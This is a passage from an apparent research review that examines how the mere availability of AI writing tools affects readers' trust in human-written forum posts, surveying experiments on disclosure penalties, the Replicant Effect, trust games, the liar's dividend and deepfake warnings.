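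Chakraborty and colleagues could not measure the availability effect because they had no threads whose members knew that AI was excluded. Adding such threads would provide *Y*(0, 0), or the best available approximation now that everyone has heard of chatbots. The results may not apply to the town's forum, because sharing Thanksgiving memories requires no decision and there were only three threads of each kind. The agents also joined as extra members, whereas a resident who posts AI text replaces something she might have written herself.

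Two other experiments vary the text or its label. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 802 readers decided how much to trust the writers of paragraphs, some written by humans alone and some with AI assistance. The instructions described every paragraph as another participant's writing, so the comparison measures the effect of the text without any announced use of AI. In the notation above, this approximates *Y*(0, *u*), with AI text present and no particular reason to suspect it. The effect of contamination may differ among wary readers, who could skip an AI post that would have misled a trusting reader.

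*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) varied whether a bot was labeled as AI. The bot added missing arguments to ten-minute group discussions about AI in healthcare, appearing as "Alex" in some groups and "Alex (AI Participant)" in others. It broadened the range of arguments under both labels. Comparing the labels shows how people respond to AI text when they know AI wrote it. An availability effect would be a change in how people respond to a human participant because AI writing is available.

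### Randomly offering AI

Researchers can also give some discussion groups an AI tool and leave others without one. Møller and colleagues assigned 680 Americans to groups of five, which discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and a universal basic income for ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four tools: a chat assistant, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation. Using the tool was optional, and the platform recorded every use.

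Comments became longer with every tool. With the chat assistant and the conversation starters, participants found each other's comments less informative. They also suspected 38–44% of the others of using AI, compared with 14% in the groups without a tool. These differences combine the effect of availability with the effect of AI text, *Y*(1, *u*) − *Y*(0, 0), and *u* was far from zero, since 64–94% of participants tried their tool at least once. *u* also depends on what counts as use. Almost everyone with the chat assistant tried it, but only 13–16% of their comments directly overlapped with its text.

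Participants learned that they had been selected to try a tool, but not whether the comments they read came from AI. They could only guess whether other members had the tool, whereas an availability effect depends on everyone knowing. A small change would address both problems. The researchers could truthfully tell all groups that half of the groups have AI, without saying which. The groups without it would then have reason to suspect AI text even though there was none. Comparing them with groups who know that nobody has AI would measure the effect of suspicion without deceiving anyone, though it would leave out the temptation that writers feel when they have the tool themselves.

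Such experiments could be analysed in the same way as a medical study, *Directional AI Advice* (2026), which gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot. It compared all the patients who had access, including those who never used the chatbot, with all those who did not. It also looked for effects on other patients of the same physicians and found no sign that the chatbot's influence had spread to them. On a forum, the people without access would be the most interesting to follow, because a loss of readers among them could not come from their own use of AI.

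Researchers often estimate the effect of use by dividing the effect of access by the share of people who used the tool. If access reduced careful reading by 4 percentage points and 40% of people used AI, the estimate would be a reduction of 10 points per user. This calculation assumes that access matters only through use. If availability itself has an effect, that assumption is false, and the calculation would wrongly count the effect of non-users' suspicion as an effect of use.

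### Bans, outages and national blocks

A forum could separate the two effects by applying a ban in two ways. Moderators would randomly assign each thread to one of three treatments.

| Treatment | AI text | What members expect |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | Present | Some AI text |
| Quiet removal | Mostly gone | Some AI text |
| Announced removal | Mostly gone | Little AI text |

The difference between no ban and quiet removal would estimate contamination, and the difference between quiet and announced removal would estimate the effect of expectations. The announcement has to be credible, or it won't change members' expectations. Quiet removal also can't stay secret for long, because people notice when their posts disappear. Members who read several threads would carry their expectations from one to another, so it would be better to randomise whole forums rather than individual threads.

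An outage removes the tool for everyone at once without anybody choosing it. But it usually lasts only hours, and readers may not know which posts were written during it. People can also switch to another chatbot or wait. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without chatbots for four working days. Some put tasks off until the study was over. Others asked people for help, though they worried about being a burden, and two found this more useful than asking a chatbot.

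One participant thought that a year without chatbots would make discussions between people more active. That would reverse substitution. The study provides little evidence about the effect of availability, because everyone around the participants still had chatbots and nobody had reason to trust the participants' writing more.

A national block lasts longer and covers more people. Some people will still get around it, and readers will know that they can. Text from abroad will also keep arriving. The block also stops people from taking private questions to chatbots, so a forum might revive because its members trust it again or only because they bring it the questions they used to ask chatbots. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by following people who had never used a chatbot and checking whether they read other members' posts more closely during the block.

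### Games with an optional AI

Economic games, in which participants' choices determine their pay, are the experiments that come closest to comparing an AI option with no option. The largest, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), had 2,905 people play five two-player games about trust, fairness, cooperation and coordination. In each interaction, one player had ChatGPT's support. In some treatments, ChatGPT was randomly assigned to make that player's decision half of the time. In others, the player could choose to delegate the decision, either openly or in secret. Half of the participants in each case could also adapt ChatGPT to their own personality, which made no difference to how others responded.

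People treated a known AI worse than a known human.

| Decision | Human decides for the other player | ChatGPT decides for the other player |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the other player with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperate in a stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Average offer when dividing 10 units | 4.81 | 4.53 |

When delegation was secret, players handed over 41% of their decisions, slightly more than the 38% when it was open. The people on the other side expected a good deal of delegation, but behaved as if they were dealing with a human. They scored 0.71 on an index of how much their choices contributed to the players' earnings, compared with 0.69 for people who knew they faced a human and 0.65 for people who knew they faced ChatGPT. If those who didn't know which they faced had averaged their behaviour towards humans and AI, they would have scored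 about 0.67.

In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, players saw no messages and got no feedback between games, so whether the other player had really delegated could not influence them. Any harm from secret delegation would have had to come from suspicion. The researchers found no such harm, which is evidence against the idea that people always withdraw trust once AI might be involved.

It is weaker evidence about forums. All six treatments included AI, so even the players who knew they faced a human were taking part in an experiment about ChatGPT. Players also had nothing to read, so giving an unknown partner the benefit of the doubt took only one choice, whereas on a forum it means spending several minutes reading a long post.

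*Trust in times of AI* (Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues, 2023) included groups without an AI option, in a game where writing mattered. One player, the trustor, could take a safe £1.25 or trust the other player, the trustee. If the trustee behaved well, the trustor had a five-in-six chance of £3, worth £2.50 on average. If not, the trustor got nothing, and the trustee got £3.50 instead of the £2.50 they would have received for behaving well. Trusting therefore earned more on average than the safe option only if more than half of trustees behaved well.

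The 1,082 participants played under one of three conditions. In the first, trustees could not send a message. In the second, they could write one freely. In the third, they could write one or pick from five promises that ChatGPT had generated, and both sides knew this. The instructions added that at most half of the people in an earlier test had recognised these promises as AI-written.

Without messages, 46% of trustees behaved well, so trusting was worth £1.14 on average, less than the safe option. With free messages, 66% behaved well, which raised the average value of trusting to £1.66, and trustors trusted more. The AI option raised good behaviour further, but trust did not rise with it. Trustees made more promises with AI's help, and trustors believed those promises less. Overall trust with the AI option did not differ significantly from trust with free messages, but it was also not significantly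 higher than trust without messages.

Bogliacino and colleagues did not find the split they had expected, with untrustworthy people leaving their promises to ChatGPT and honest people writing their own. The trustors' doubts about AI promises therefore had little basis in who used them. This resembles the worry that forum readers may discount a sincere writer because of the tool.

The most suggestive finding is that trustors trusted trustees who sent nothing less than they trusted those in the condition without messages, perhaps because the silent trustees could easily have made a promise and didn't. They were trusted less even though they used no AI. But part of that loss may come from staying silent when they could have sent any kind of message, with or without AI. Forum members who stay silent would rarely be judged this way, since most readers of a forum never post.

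The difference between the free-message and AI conditions again reflects both the availability of AI and its use. To separate them, the experimenters could show the same handwritten messages to two sets of trustors and tell only one set that some trustees had an AI option. Greevink's *AI-Powered Promises* (2023) registered another trust game about the availability of language models. *Persuasion Through AI-Enhanced Communication* registered a comparison of no message, human messages and AI-assisted messages in a game about generosity.

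A promise in such a game takes seconds to read and concerns one person's intentions, while a forum post may give reasons that are harder to assess. An experiment closer to deliberation would have groups choose between two plans after their members had a chance to read each other's arguments, and would let participants earn money from another task instead of reading. It could test whether people who know that AI is available open fewer arguments, and whether their groups choose the worse plan more often, even when humans wrote all the arguments.

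## Do readers distrust human writing because AI exists?

The residents know that chatbots exist, and a news story or a suspicious comment sometimes reminds them, but they see no label showing whether their neighbour used one to write about delivery vans. Many experiments on trust in AI writing do supply a label, and measure how much worse readers think of a writer once they know that AI was involved. In other experiments, researchers say only that AI may have written a text, or do not mention AI at all. Readers in these experiments are in much the same position as the residents, so only these experiments can show directly whether the availability of AI makes people distrust human writing.

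### What a label measures

In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) asked 261 people in Japan to read several texts and rate their authors. The texts included a persuasive comment on a news article, a campaign speech and an essay disputing a scientific theory. After each rating, the researchers told participants that AI had written or edited a certain percentage of the text, highlighted those sentences, and asked for a new rating. The researchers made up the percentages, since AI had written all the texts.

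The higher the percentage, the further people lowered their ratings of the author's trustworthiness, competence and likability. Some called the author lazy, and others doubted that the author had checked the facts. Trust fell further for letters to friends than for factual descriptions. This drop in ratings is called a disclosure penalty.

A disclosure penalty is not an availability effect, because it depends on readers learning something about a particular text. *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, by the researchers Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar, uses a simple model that connects the two. A reader who is unsure where a message came from forms an impression somewhere between the one a human writer would get and the one an AI user would get, depending on how likely AI use seems. An honest writer therefore loses

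*probability the reader gives to AI use* × *disclosure penalty*.

Suppose readers rate a post 20 points lower on a 100-point scale when they believe AI wrote it. If they think there is a 10% chance that AI wrote a particular post, its human author loses 2 points. If they don't suspect AI at all, she loses nothing. If people got used to AI and the penalty halved, but suspicion rose from 10% to 30%, she would lose 3 points instead of 2. Labelling experiments measure only the penalty, not how likely readers think it is that an unlabelled post was written by AI.

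In the Japanese study, some people raised their opinion of an author after learning that the text contained no AI writing. This news should not have changed their opinion if they already trusted the author completely, so they may have suspected AI use before seeing any label. But they may also have given extra credit for human work, which Nakano and colleagues compare to the premium on products sold as handmade.

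### The Replicant Effect

The best-known evidence that suspicion alone can lower trust predates ChatGPT. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, showed Americans short profiles of hosts on Airbnb, a site where people rent out their homes. Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether each host would keep a clean and safe home, care about a guest's needs and deal honestly. Real hosts had written every profile, so any effect must have come from what participants believed about the profiles.

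In the first experiment, 389 people rated the same ten profiles. The researchers told half of them that the hosts had written the profiles, and the other half that an AI system had written them all. Average trust was 66.6 in both groups.

In the second experiment, the researchers told about 200 people that AI had written some of the profiles, without saying which. The more strongly participants suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted the host. For profiles that had seemed very trustworthy in earlier research, trust was about 12.5 points lower when participants were sure AI had written them than when they were sure a human had. For profiles that had seemed untrustworthy, the difference was about 4 points. This result alone does not show that suspicion lowered trust, because disliking a profile may have led people to suspect that AI wrote it.

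The third experiment dealt with that problem. The researchers had people judge 100 profiles, then chose the 15 that sounded most like AI and the 15 that sounded most human. They randomly divided 208 new participants into four groups, each of which rated profiles of both types. The averages below are derived from the paper's regression results.

| What participants believed | Human-sounding profiles | AI-sounding profiles | All profiles |
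|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote all the profiles | 69.3 | 71.1 | 70.2 |
| AI wrote some; no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| AI wrote some; labels showed which | 71.3 | 68.7 | 70.0 |
| AI wrote some; participants guessed which before rating | 69.4 | 66.2 | 67.8 |

People trusted hosts whose profiles sounded AI-written slightly more than other hosts when they thought hosts had written all the profiles, but trusted them less when they thought AI had written some. Jakesch and colleagues named this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

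The researchers had thought readers might distrust hosts because they didn't know whether a person or AI wrote the profiles, but hosts lost trust even when labels identified the source. The researchers favour the explanation that readers use a profile's source to judge its host only when the source stands out, as it does when AI wrote some profiles and people wrote others. If AI wrote every profile, knowing this would not help readers choose between hosts. The loss of trust was also larger when labels or questions drew attention to the source, which fits this explanation.

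The first two rows of the table, where participants saw human text without labels, offer the closest comparison to an availability effect. Between those rows, the AI-sounding profiles lost less than a point, while the human-sounding ones gained about two, although a gain of that size could be due to chance. Overall trust in the profiles did not fall, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that people distrust all human writing once AI might be involved. It supports the narrower claim that writers who happen to sound like a machine lose trust relative to writers who don't. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) examines whether some social groups come under more suspicion than others.

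*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* also lists later reports of the Replicant Effect in chats, online dating and email. In the email research, however, recipients were less trusting after researchers told them that AI had been involved, which is a disclosure penalty. The Airbnb participants who saw no labels had also heard that AI had written some of the profiles, whereas members of a forum with no AI text know only that AI could have written some of the posts.

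### What readers think when nobody mentions AI

Zhu and Molnar tested how readers judge a writer when nobody raises the question of AI use. In November 2024, they asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email of about 230 words from someone named Alex. Depending on the version, Alex was thanking a close friend, applying to be a nanny, applying for an office job or giving a colleague feedback. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The researchers combined these ratings into a score, with 0 as the average for everyone who read the same email.

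| What participants learned | Average score | Difference from the human-written case, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Alex wrote the email without AI | 0.39 | – |
| Nothing | 0.43 | 0.07 higher |
| Either Alex or AI could have written it | 0.13 | 0.43 lower |
| AI wrote the whole email | −0.94 | 1.69 lower |

The disclosure penalty was very large, but participants who heard nothing about AI rated Alex about as highly as those who knew Alex had written every word. The small difference between these two groups could easily be due to chance, and its margin of error allows a loss of at most about 0.08 on this score, or 6% of the disclosure penalty.

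Participants knew about chatbots, and 46% of the whole sample had used one to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. On average, they estimated that 42% of Americans had ever done so, but only 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues. In the commitment game, the reader infers that the writer will be tempted to use AI and stops reading. Most of these participants apparently never started reasoning this way, even though they had all the information they needed to do so.

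But when the researchers reminded participants that AI could have written the email, Alex's score fell by about a fifth as much as it did when they disclosed that Alex had used AI. In Zhu and Molnar's model, this means that participants acted as if there were a 19% chance that Alex had used it. They may have thought it was more likely than that but given Alex the benefit of the doubt, because wrongly accusing a friend seems worse than being fooled by one. Forum members have less reason to give a stranger the benefit of the doubt, since they can scroll past a post without accusing anyone.

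ChatGPT wrote all the emails in the experiment, which limits what we can learn from it about human writing. People who do not suspect chatbot text seem unlikely to suspect an ordinary human email. But they might suspect a human email that was unusually stiff or had some other feature people associate with AI, and the experiment did not include any such emails.

The results are compatible with the Replicant Effect. In the Airbnb experiments, participants rated AI-sounding profiles as less trustworthy only after the researchers told them that AI had written some of the profiles. In both cases, people with no particular reason to think about AI judged the writer as they would any other.

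### Does greater awareness change this?

Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 other Americans. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that the new scenarios included an apology by text message, a social media post about an internship and a dating profile. The result was the same, and people who were told nothing about AI also assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as someone known to have written without AI.

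Molnar told Dolan he was most surprised that heavy users of AI weren't more suspicious of other people's messages. In The Conversation, he adds that people who used AI at least every other day penalised disclosed AI use slightly less than people who rarely or never used it. If that difference reflects experience with AI, the penalty could shrink as more people use chatbots, without suspicion increasing. The availability of AI would then be less of a threat to human writers.

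That evidence ends in mid-2025, and suspicion may depend more on having been fooled by AI than on using it. Molnar told Dolan that universities may be a "bubble" because teachers there now have to look for AI use as part of their job. He and Zhu are testing whether people become wary when the stakes are high or after a bad experience of their own. Forum members who have spent evenings answering chatbot posts may be suspicious in the way university teachers are, rather than trusting like a circle of friends. On the Indian crisis helpline, suspicion grew over time but stayed rare.

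A more recent experiment also found no trust penalty for AI-revised writing when nobody mentioned AI to the readers. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, took six LinkedIn posts written before 2020 and had two AI models revise them. Each of 214 people rated one original and three revised posts, all on different subjects. The revised posts scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale, which is not a detectable difference.

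This result is weaker evidence about the effect of AI's availability than it seems. If readers had become wary of every post on LinkedIn, they would have rated the human and revised posts equally lower, and the study would still have found no difference. Detecting a general loss of trust would have required another group of readers who knew that nobody had used AI, like the one in Zhu and Molnar's experiment.

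At the end, 64% of participants agreed that they had judged the posts partly by whether they sounded like AI. But the researchers had already asked them which posts were human-written, so they may have been remembering a concern that began only with that question. Those who agreed tended to rate the revised posts slightly lower than the originals, but the correlation was weak. If even half of them remembered correctly, unprompted suspicion is much more common on LinkedIn now than it was among the email readers of 2024.

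### What happens when readers look for AI

Joos and colleagues' participants often misjudged whether posts were human-written or AI-altered. They recognised 67% of the original posts as human-written, judged 22% to be AI-altered, and could not decide on the rest. They judged 43% of the AI-altered posts to be human-written and correctly identified another 43%.

These error rates would hurt human writers most where AI text is rare. On a forum with 95 human posts and 5 AI posts, readers who judged as these participants did would suspect about 21 of the human posts and 2 of the AI posts, so nine out of ten suspected posts would be human. If readers skipped everything they suspected, human writers would lose more than a fifth of their audience. This calculation assumes that forum members question the origin of every post, but the email experiments suggest they don't.

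Expertise does not seem to help. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 people who knew machine learning, most of whom had or were completing a doctorate. Each participant judged three abstracts, the short summaries at the start of research papers. One was original, one was edited by AI, and one was generated by AI from the full paper. All the papers appeared before ChatGPT. Of the participants, 36 were told which kind of abstract they were reading each time, and the other 33 had to guess.

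Participants who guessed suspected AI in 18 of 32 judgements of the original abstracts. In 15 they thought AI had edited the abstract, and in 3 that it had written all of it. Yet they took 20 of 33 fully AI-generated abstracts for purely human work. One participant attributed an AI-generated abstract to "a well educated researcher", and another thought the complicated phrases in a human-written one were probably AI's.

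The experiment included the comparison needed to test for an availability effect, between readers who knew that a human wrote the text and readers who didn't know. On a scale from −2 to 2, trust in the original abstracts and the research behind them averaged 0.78 among participants who knew the source and 0.38 among those who didn't. At first sight, human authors lose substantial trust when readers don't know the source.

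However, AI-edited abstracts gained even more from disclosure, rising from 0.28 to 0.83, while fully AI-generated ones hardly changed. Perhaps participants disliked having to guess, whatever the answer was. The groups were also small, and Akpinar and colleagues tested whether each average differed from zero, which doesn't show that the two groups differed from each other. The result is at most a reason to repeat the experiment with more people.

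Their participants' comments suggest another kind of harm. People who did not know the source often looked for signs of AI in the tone, grammar and choice of pronouns. People who did know it wrote more about whether the abstract supported its claims with figures or explained what was new. Readers who wonder who wrote a text may therefore give less attention to what it says. For example, a neighbour who is trying to decide whether eight paragraphs sound like a chatbot is less likely to ask which mornings the writer counted the vans.

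Participants did some of this detective work because the researchers had asked them to guess. Chakraborty and colleagues had also raised the possibility of AI in their consent form, before the discussions began. Such experiments show how people behave once they wonder about AI, but not how often they would wonder about it unprompted.

### When suspicion arises without a prompt

Online book reviews show what readers say without a researcher asking. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analyzed 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestsellers on Amazon in early 2026. An AI model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and Dibia checked a sample by hand. The model flagged 38 reviews (4.4%), but two of them did not accuse the book of being AI-written.

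| Category | Critical reviews that suspected AI authorship |
|---|---|
| Generative AI | 35.1% |
| Gardening | 5.7% |
| Computer security | 5.4% |
| AI and semantics | 3.1% |
| Machine theory | 3.0% |
| Motivational self-help | 1.8% |
| Programming languages | 1.0% |
| American history | 0.8% |

The first row covers only 37 reviews, and its 13 accusations are all about three books. In the other seven categories combined, reviewers suspected AI in 3% of cases.

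These percentages could overstate or understate how suspicious readers are. Dibia collected only critical reviews, mostly those that Amazon users had voted most helpful, and satisfied readers have less reason to accuse a writer of using AI. But people who suspected a book was AI-written before buying it probably never bought or reviewed it. Many of the accusations may also be correct, since AI-written books are now common on Amazon.

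At least two reviewers who suspected AI were certainly wrong, because the books came out before ChatGPT existed. One wrote in 2024 that AI had generated most of a book from 2018, and another wrote in 2025 that a book from 2019 read as if copied from ChatGPT. Both blamed AI for human writing without being prompted, but that does not mean AI caused the bad reviews. Reviewers who suspected AI complained far more than other critics about shallow content and poor presentation. A few years earlier, they might have called the books padded or formulaic and given them just as few stars. The availability of AI may have changed how they explained the books' faults more than their opinion of the books.

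The accusations also show what triggers suspicion. In gardening, some reviewers pointed to odd pictures or to an author they could find no trace of. In computer security, all six accusations concerned guides to professional exams, which tend to sound alike because they follow a published list of topics. In the category about generative AI, the subject may have made readers think of AI, although those books may also contain more AI text. Across all categories, seven of the 36 genuine accusations included no evidence.

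If forum members react in the same way, suspicion will be most common in arguments about AI itself and in formulaic writing such as planning objections. Dull posts will attract more suspicion than lively ones. The resident who counted vans risks suspicion because her post is long and orderly, although her details about the street may reassure people who reach them. A post that reads like a message from a friend will probably not be suspected.

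### From ratings to reading

Nearly all of this evidence concerns what people think of a writer. Jakesch and colleagues note that they did not measure whether anyone would rent from the hosts, and Joos and colleagues note that ratings may not carry over to liking, commenting or sharing. Deliberation depends on whether people read an argument, answer it and let it change their minds.

A small difference in ratings can change which option people choose. In the Airbnb experiment, AI-sounding profiles scored 1.8 points higher than human-sounding ones when participants believed that hosts had written every profile, but 1.3 points lower when they believed that some were written by AI. A guest who booked the more trusted host would have switched from the AI-sounding profile to the human-sounding one. Likewise, a forum member with time to read one more post may choose the one that sounds less like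 a chatbot, even if the other seems almost as good.

A large difference in ratings may also have no effect on behaviour. When Akpinar and colleagues showed participants all three versions of an abstract and told them which was which, 55% preferred the one that AI had edited. On Amazon, Dibia found no sign that books accused of AI authorship ranked lower. However, all the books were bestsellers, so the sample would have missed any that had lost their buyers.

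The most relevant outcome is whether arguments still persuade people. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Labels attributed the messages to AI or to a human expert, and most participants believed them. The messages changed people's views, and the labels did not affect the size of the change.

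In Zhu and Molnar's model, this would mean that the disclosure penalty is zero when the outcome is persuasion rather than the writer's reputation. Suspicion would then not make an argument less convincing to people who read it, but it could still do harm by discouraging people from reading it. These experiments could not detect that harm because the researchers gave every participant the text and asked them to read it.

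## Can genuine arguments be dismissed as AI-written?

People can dismiss an argument as AI-written even if they don't believe it is. A neighbour who wants the high street closed all day can reply "ChatGPT wrote this" to a resident's post about delivery vans. The resident can't easily prove him wrong, and the neighbour avoids having to say anything about deliveries.

In 2019, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described a similar tactic for dismissing genuine recordings. They used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that someone caught on tape gets from the existence of convincing fakes. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, explains that, in theory, false claims that a genuine recording is AI-generated become more persuasive when people learn how realistic fakes have become. The tactic relies only on the possibility of a fake, since the recording itself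 is real.

People can also make this mistake honestly. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, describe a Pennsylvania case in which police accused a woman of making a deepfake (a realistic computer-generated video) of high school cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye", but forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation.

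### Why the believed share of fakes matters

Suppose a viewer believes that a share *q* of damaging recordings of politicians are fake. A detector catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If a recording passes, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

*chance that it is genuine* = 0.95(1 − *q*) / (0.95(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q*).

| Share she believes is fake | Chance that this recording is genuine | Doubt that a liar can exploit |
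|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 97% | 3% |
| 30% | 88% | 12% |
| 50% | 76% | 24% |

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use this formula with the actual share of fakes as *q*. But a viewer can only use the share she believes is fake. If 1% of recordings are fake and she thinks 30% are, her doubt is nearly forty times what it should be. If fakes disappeared without her knowing, her doubt would stay at 12%, and every denial that benefited from it would be false.

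Such overestimates are plausible. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, asked people what share of social media accounts are bots, meaning accounts that software at least partly controls. The average answer was 31.9%. For Twitter, the company estimated 5% and Elon Musk claimed 20%. After participants tried to pick out the bots among twenty profiles, without learning whether they were right, their average answer rose to 37.8%. The experiments had no control group, so answering the same question twice may explain part of the rise. If people judged accounts with the detector described above, raising the believed share from 15% to 31.9% would increase their doubt about a genuine account from 5% to 13%.

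The politician's denial adds to this doubt only if some guilty politicians would have confessed. Suppose half of them would, while everyone framed by a fake denies it. A viewer who believes that 10% of recordings are fake should then lower her estimate of the chance that the recording is genuine from 97% to 93% after a denial. If all guilty politicians deny, her estimate should stay at 97%. The tactic should therefore become less convincing as more liars use it, although a denial may still remind viewers that fakes exist.

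Proof of origin protects people who have it but makes those without it look more suspicious. In one of Darapaneni and colleagues' examples, 30% of recordings are fake and a detector catches 90% of the fakes. If no recordings are signed, one that passes the detector is 96% likely to be genuine. If 90% of genuine recordings carried an unforgeable digital signature, an unsigned recording that passed would be only 69% likely to be genuine, because most of the genuine recordings would no longer be among the unsigned ones. A forum could have the same problem if most members attached a record of how they typed their posts, because someone who drafted hers on paper would look more suspicious than before.

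### From recordings to arguments

Readers can judge an argument without knowing its source, whereas a recording of a politician's remark is worthless as evidence if somebody faked the recording. Suppose someone argues that closing a street from ten would leave most deliveries undisturbed because most arrive before nine. Replying "ChatGPT wrote this" doesn't answer that argument. At most, it gives a hurried reader a reason to doubt that anybody checked when the deliveries arrive.

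That premise rests on the resident's testimony, and testimony depends on who wrote it. The same is true of statements of preference, such as the baker's offer to accept a closure from ten. Counts of how many people hold a view also depend on authorship, because each message should stand for one person.

Even here, AI wording alone doesn't discredit a text. If the resident counted the vans and asked a chatbot to describe what she found, her testimony is still evidence. An objector who had AI write his letter still objects. The damaging claim is that nobody saw the vans or that no real person sent the letter, and an accuser can leave readers to assume this by saying only that the text is AI-written.

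Neighbours can question a witness, and the council can telephone the baker, but a large count is hard to defend. Suppose 300 residents write against the closure and 200 write in favour, all sincerely. A councillor who believes that 40% of the objections are fake will count 180 against and 200 in favour. In general, the apparent majority changes sides if the share of objections she dismisses exceeds

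1 − *messages in favour* / *messages against*,

which is one third in this example. She doesn't have to identify a single fake. Checking may settle little, since hardly any of the apparent senders replied to the agency in the California case about gas appliances.

Reading the messages more carefully might not help much either. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 people to distinguish posts by bots from posts by humans in discussion threads, and the participants did poorly. Radivojevic and colleagues name government surveys and online communication with regulators among the forms of participation that AI text could affect.

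People can also exploit this doubt to disown what they wrote themselves. If the baker's offer becomes inconvenient, he can say that somebody must have generated it in his name. This is closer to the original liar's dividend than an attack on an opponent's post is, because he is denying evidence about himself. Such denials could be especially harmful in a negotiation, where people make concessions in return for the concessions of others.

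### When politicians claim that a story is fake

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether such denials work. In five experiments with 15,287 American adults, participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some read about it, and in two experiments others watched the video. In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response or a statement in which the politician falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another urged supporters to rally against the politician's opponents. The researchers wrote these statements and told participants so afterwards.

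The table shows how much each claim raised support for the politician compared with silence, in standard deviations.

| False claim | Written report, four experiments combined | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is hard to know what is true" | 0.17 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who saw either false claim, between 32% and 34% said so. The claims worked even on supporters of the other party, though the appeal against opponents worked best on supporters of the politician's own party.

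It is unclear whether participants had to disbelieve the scandal to forgive it. In the early experiments, belief did not change significantly. In the last experiment, which used a clearer question, 44% of those who saw no response believed the politician had really made the remark, compared with 35–36% of those who saw a false denial. The denials helped the politicians but did not change trust in the media.

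The difference between text and video fits the theory if people think video is harder to fake. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments with video, and one of the two claims worked against video in the later experiment. Schiff and colleagues also suggest that recent elections had made participants more partisan. Text and video may also differ because politicians called the video a deepfake but called the written story false and misleading, which requires people to believe less. Video generators have improved greatly since 2022, so video may now offer less protection against a false denial.

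The written reports also differ from forum posts, because a reader who doubts a news story doubts that the politician made the remark, not that a human wrote the story. False claims of misinformation won more support than an apology, but Schiff and colleagues report only that they were at least as effective as a simple denial. Some of the benefit may therefore come from denial itself, which politicians used long before AI. Although the experiments are good evidence that the baker could disown his offer, they are weak evidence that a neighbour could defeat the argument about vans by calling it AI-written. In the earlier experiment on policy messages, labelling arguments as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

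### Warnings about deepfakes

Ternovski and colleagues studied what happens when people see a general warning about deepfakes but nobody denies that a particular video is real. In their first experiment, in 2020, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real video and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also saw a warning above the video, which said that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said but did not say that this video was fake.

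Participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether the video was a deepfake. The warning raised their suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and of the real video by 0.73 points, but it did not make them better at telling the two apart. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

The second experiment used only a real video, from 2002, in which the Republican politician Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Among 1,925 people who knew his party, the warning that videos can be faked increased the share who thought this one was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also caused a 14-percentage-point drop in the share who correctly said that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

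This is close to an availability effect, since the second experiment contained no fakes. It also affected what people believed about a politician's position, which matters for deliberation. But the warning appeared directly above the video, so participants could reasonably take it as a hint that the video was fake. Ternovski and colleagues did not measure how long the effect lasted, and they note that political deepfakes were still uncommon. In a newer study reported by PsyPost, media literacy warnings had almost no measurable effect on people who watched deepfakes of politicians, but that result does not show how warnings affect belief in real videos.

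On a forum, the equivalent would be a banner saying that AI can write convincing posts. The banner might make readers doubt the van count, but it would give them less reason to doubt that, if the count is right, a ten o'clock start would suit the shops.

### Do accusations follow disagreement?

Twitter users were calling each other bots long before ChatGPT. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, collected 22 million English-language replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot", and trained a language model that identified about 9 million of them as accusations of being a bot. Accusations made up an average of 17% of these replies each year before 2017 and 46% from 2017 on.

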